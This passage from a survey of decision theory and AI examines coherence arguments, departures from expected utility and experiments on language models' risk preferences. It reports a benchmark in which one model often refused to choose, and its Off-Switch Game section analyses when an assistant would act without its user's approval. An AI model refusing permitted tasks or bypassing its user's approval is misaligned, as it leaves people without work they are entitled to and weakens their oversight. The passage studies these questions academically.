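Bales challenges the first premise by observing that nobody has found a true money pump for continuity. An agent that violates this axiom may pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and also pay a penny to avoid a 1% or one-in-a-billion risk. Each penny buys a reduction in risk, even though the pattern looks odd. An AI system that regards endless suffering as infinitely bad might behave this way, and it isn't clear that anyone could profit from it. Defenders of the argument could drop continuity and settle for a weaker conclusion.

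Bales's objection to the second premise is more damaging. A money pump can harm an agent only if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and can offer the right trades. Such a person could often cheat an expected utility maximizer too, by lying to it, threatening it or knowing more than it does about the stock market. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet these companies survive in competitive markets.

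Removing the violations also takes effort that developers could instead put into teaching the system about finance, which might protect it better from exploitation. And no computer can maximize expected utility exactly if the description of the world is detailed enough. Bales therefore expects systems only to come closer to expected utility in the situations they meet most often, and where exploitation is a real danger.

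Bales thinks the conclusion that a system would maximize expected utility predicts little, because any behaviour fits some utility function unless we limit what the system might value. We would have to base those limits on evidence about how developers train the system, and that evidence may be more useful for predicting its behaviour than expected utility theory.

### Pressure toward coherence

Katja Grace defends a weaker claim in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). She argues that the possibility of loss gives agents an incentive to become more coherent, though perhaps a very weak one. For the incentive to change an agent, four things must hold:

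- The agent can detect the conflict among its preferences.
- The likely losses are large enough to be worth preventing.
- The prospect of loss motivates it to become coherent.
- It can change its preferences.

Developers who meet similar conditions could also make the change for it.

In a companion essay for AI Impacts, Grace answers the point that any behaviour fits some utility function. She imagines two couples in parked cars, one happy to stay and the other unable to agree on where to go. Only the second couple has a reason to change something. Similarly, an agent whose actual preferences conflict has a reason to revise them, even if an observer could invent a utility function that fits everything it has done. This is a good reply for circular preferences, where the conflict leads the agent to waste resources by its own standards.

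It is less clear that this pressure would lead agents to satisfy independence. Consider an agent with the preferences in Yudkowsky's example that can rewrite itself before the coin toss. If it becomes an expected utility maximizer over money, it must give up either its preference for the sure million or its preference for the 45% chance of $5 million. If it becomes resolute, it can keep both and still avoid paying the second penny, so the resolute design is better by its own standards at that moment. Bales makes a similar point about an agent with circular preferences, which may not want to build a coherent successor because the successor would pay for things the agent doesn't want. So an agent that corrects itself could end up resolute and risk-weighted, unless it comes to share Gustafsson's doubts about following a plan once the reasons for it have lapsed.

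Repeated gambles may push such an agent toward expected utility in practice. *On The Independence Axiom* discusses Stuart Armstrong's 2009 argument that an agent facing many independent gambles of limited size should treat them almost as if only their averages mattered, even if it rejects the independence axiom. Thoma reaches much the same result for Buchak's theory. *On The Independence Axiom* objects that gains and losses often compound, so the average growth rate matters more than the average payoff. But an agent can maximize the growth rate of its wealth by maximizing the expected logarithm of that wealth, which is a form of expected utility, so compounding alone doesn't favour giving up the axiom.

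Grace notes that people are still "insistently incoherent on the Allais paradox" after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. She treats this as weak evidence about AI, since computers have quickly learned to do things that took humans far longer. Evolution may also never have selected strongly against these choices.

### Designs that depart on purpose

Some alignment researchers have proposed ideals of rational agency that deliberately violate the axioms. In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy began to develop with a collaborator around 2020, an agent has sets of probability assignments and picks the policy with the best worst-case expected utility. The motive, unlike Ellsberg's, is that an agent is much smaller than the world it lives in, so the true description of the world may be too complicated for it to consider. A set of probability assignments lets it rely on the regularities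 it can describe while assuming nothing about the rest.

The rule resembles maxmin, but the agent updates differently. For each probability assignment, it keeps track of how much utility its policy would have gained in the events that didn't happen. With Al-Najjar and Weinstein's contract on white, an ordinary maxmin agent plans to bet on black but switches to red after learning that the ball isn't white. An infra-Bayesian agent still counts the $100 it would have won on white. The more of the 20 non-red balls are white, the fewer are black, so the two effects cancel out. Including the white payoff, betting on black is worth $66.67 and betting on red only $33.33, so the agent keeps to its plan. The rule formalizes Machina's idea about past risks and raises the same question of why they should still matter.

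Scott Garrabrant's geometric rationality gives up independence partly for the sake of fairness. In his example, a married couple, Alice and Bob, are choosing where to live. Alice would rather live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. One version of the theory ranks options by the product of the two people's expected utilities. These illustrative utilities reproduce his story:

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
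|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Boston | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 80% chance of California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| 80% chance of California, otherwise Boston | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.37 |

California has a utility of 0.4 for Alice and 1 for Bob. If the only choice is between Atlanta and Boston, the couple pick Boston. But if Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California, they plan to move to Atlanta if he doesn't get it, because the chance of California already favours him. This reversal violates Independence, since the chance of California is the same whether they plan to fall back on Atlanta or Boston.

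If the job falls through, the couple still move to Atlanta, and they won't pay even a penny to switch to Boston. Like the mother who tossed a coin, they can say that Bob has had his chance. A critic can reply, as Broome does about the mother, that "Atlanta after Bob had a good chance of California" is a different outcome from plain Atlanta. Garrabrant thinks one person can also treat their own competing preferences this way. This is harder to defend, because it isn't obvious that a person's wishes have claims against each other as two people do. The argument applies more naturally to an AI system that acts on behalf of many users.

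### Agents that might not defer to people

Which of these designs developers choose may matter for safety. Neth examines the Off-Switch Game, a model Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. In the game, an AI assistant aims to satisfy its user but is unsure what she wants. It can act at once, do nothing, or propose the act and let her approve or reject it. If it maximizes expected utility and she always decides correctly, it does best by letting her decide.

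Suppose the assistant is considering booking a hotel, and the booking's utility for the user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once has an expected utility of 40. If the assistant asks first, there is a 90% chance that the user approves, with an average utility of 45, and otherwise the utility is 0. Asking therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

Neth warns that this result depends on the value of information, and that agents who follow Buchak's theory or use sets of probabilities sometimes refuse free information. In the basic game, though, asking can't turn out worse than booking. If the user wants the hotel, she gets it either way, and if she doesn't, asking prevents an unwanted booking. Buchak's agent respects dominance, so it asks too, and the maxmin agent has no reason not to ask.

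The decision theories recommend different choices when the user's answer can mislead. Neth supposes that the user has a small probability ε of approving a booking she doesn't want or rejecting one she does. The expected utility of asking is then 40.5 − 41ε, so an expected utility maximizer books without asking if ε is above about 1.2%. With the same numbers, an agent that follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² keeps asking until ε reaches about 2%, because it cares more about avoiding a bad booking. A maxmin agent may be less cooperative. If it thinks ε could be anything from 0 to 5%, it values asking at 38.45 and books the hotel without asking, even if 1% is the best estimate.

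So departures from expected utility can make an agent more or less willing to defer, and maximizing expected utility doesn't guarantee deference either. Neth adds that an expected utility maximizer may also refuse information if it isn't certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Developers could build only expected utility maximizers, but many people care about risk and ambiguity and may want their assistants to care about them too.

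### How language models choose

Current language models offer some evidence about whether more capable systems come closer to expected utility. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between many pairs of outcomes described in words, and fitted utilities to the outcomes and to lotteries over them. In larger models, a lottery's fitted utility was closer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities.

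That is what convergence would look like, but a good fit on average doesn't rule out Allais preferences. If $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1, Gambles 1 and 2 differ in expected utility by only 0.001. A model could value most lotteries at very close to their expected utility and still give extra weight to certainty when choosing between these two.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, gave models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. GPT-4.1 was indifferent at a sure amount of 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which Mikaelson and colleagues count as risk-neutral. Most of the newest models also gave nearly the same answers however the question was worded. Mikaelson and colleagues think this is because newer models more often calculate the expected value and choose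 by it.

Claude Opus 5 was an exception. It was more cautious, and its point of indifference moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the choices together or one at a time. Claude Opus 5.5 was more cautious still and often refused to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that building larger models doesn't inevitably make them risk neutral.

Their measure doesn't distinguish expected utility from rival theories. A cautious model could still be maximizing expected utility, with a concave utility function. Every gamble also had even odds, so a model that follows Buchak's theory would look risk-neutral if its risk function gave a 50% chance a weight of exactly ½, even if it gave a 99% chance much less weight than certainty.

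Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, directly tested whether language models satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Models satisfied them more often when they reasoned at length before answering. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, also weighted outcomes almost exactly by their stated probabilities, so any certainty effect would be small. But when offered a choice between a bet at known even odds and a bet on an unknown mixture, it strongly favoured the known odds.

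Tak and colleagues matched the two bets in expected value, so a model that rated both bets equally and used known odds to break the tie would make the same choices without violating any axiom. The result therefore doesn't establish that calculation removes one departure from expected utility and leaves the other, although it looks that way. To show real ambiguity aversion, the model would have to accept a smaller prize or worse odds to avoid the unknown mixture, whichever colour it bet on.

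*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that most models have nearly complete preferences and respect stochastic dominance. They do worst on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is a different condition from the independence axiom. The completeness result also needs careful interpretation because, as Thornley points out, an agent that has to choose will do so even if it has no ranking of the options.

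### What such tests can show

Language models learn from human writing, which includes discussions of these problems. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), for instance, includes a prompt for Ellsberg's question about ambiguity aversion. A model that chooses the known urn may be repeating what people usually choose, and one that is indifferent may be repeating what textbooks recommend, so neither answer shows what intelligence alone would lead to. Training that rewards correct answers to mathematics problems could also teach a model to compute averages, whether or not the model is at risk of exploitation.

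Experimenters can check for copying by changing what a model reads before it chooses. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), ChatGPT and Qwen read experimental results in which people either avoided losses or sought gains, and then decided whether to accept lotteries. If a model's choices follow whichever results it has just read, they are poor evidence of a stable attitude to risk. Researchers could run the same test with Allais's problem, using unfamiliar prizes and invented reports of what most people choose.

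Which lotteries a person chooses between also matters. *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* (Lim and Strzalecki, 2026) shows that a finite set of choices can satisfy every axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern and still fit no utility function. Allais's two choices are an example. If someone has chosen only between Gambles 1 and 2 and between Gambles 3 and 4, neither pair consists of mixtures of the other pair, so a program that checks the axioms one by one finds no violation. The conflict appears only when we add a choice the person never made, between a sure $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million.

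Lim and Strzalecki propose a stronger axiom that catches the conflict directly. It compares the differences between the options:

| | Chance of $0 | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 minus Gamble 2 | −1% | +11% | −10% |
| Gamble 3 minus Gamble 4 | −1% | +11% | −10% |

The axiom requires the agent to choose the same way in two pairs if their differences are the same, or if one set of differences is a positive multiple of the other. For larger sets of choices, it also covers combinations of several differences.

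Randomly generated lotteries almost never have this structure. Lim and Strzalecki prove that if an experimenter draws the prizes from a continuous range, some utility function will fit the subject's choices with probability one, whatever those choices are. They found no violations of expected utility in a collection of about 13,000 randomly drawn choice problems that researchers also use to train models. When they required utility to rise with money, they found violations by 414 of the 2,035 people whose problems could reveal one. A model might therefore pass a large test of random lotteries and still make Allais's choices, and training on such data can't teach it whether people maximize expected utility in the general sense.

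Lim and Strzalecki's approach also helps with noise, which matters for models that answer the same question differently each time. Gambles 1 and 2 differ in expected utility by exactly as much as Gambles 3 and 4. Under the standard model of random error, an expected utility maximizer should therefore choose Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 as often as it chooses Gamble 3 over Gamble 4. This doesn't hold for the common-ratio problem, where scaling down the chances also shrinks the difference in expected utility. An experimenter can put both of Allais's decisions to a language model thousands of times in fresh conversations, which is impossible with a person. If the model chose Gamble 1 much more often than Gamble 3, random error of this kind couldn't explain the gap.
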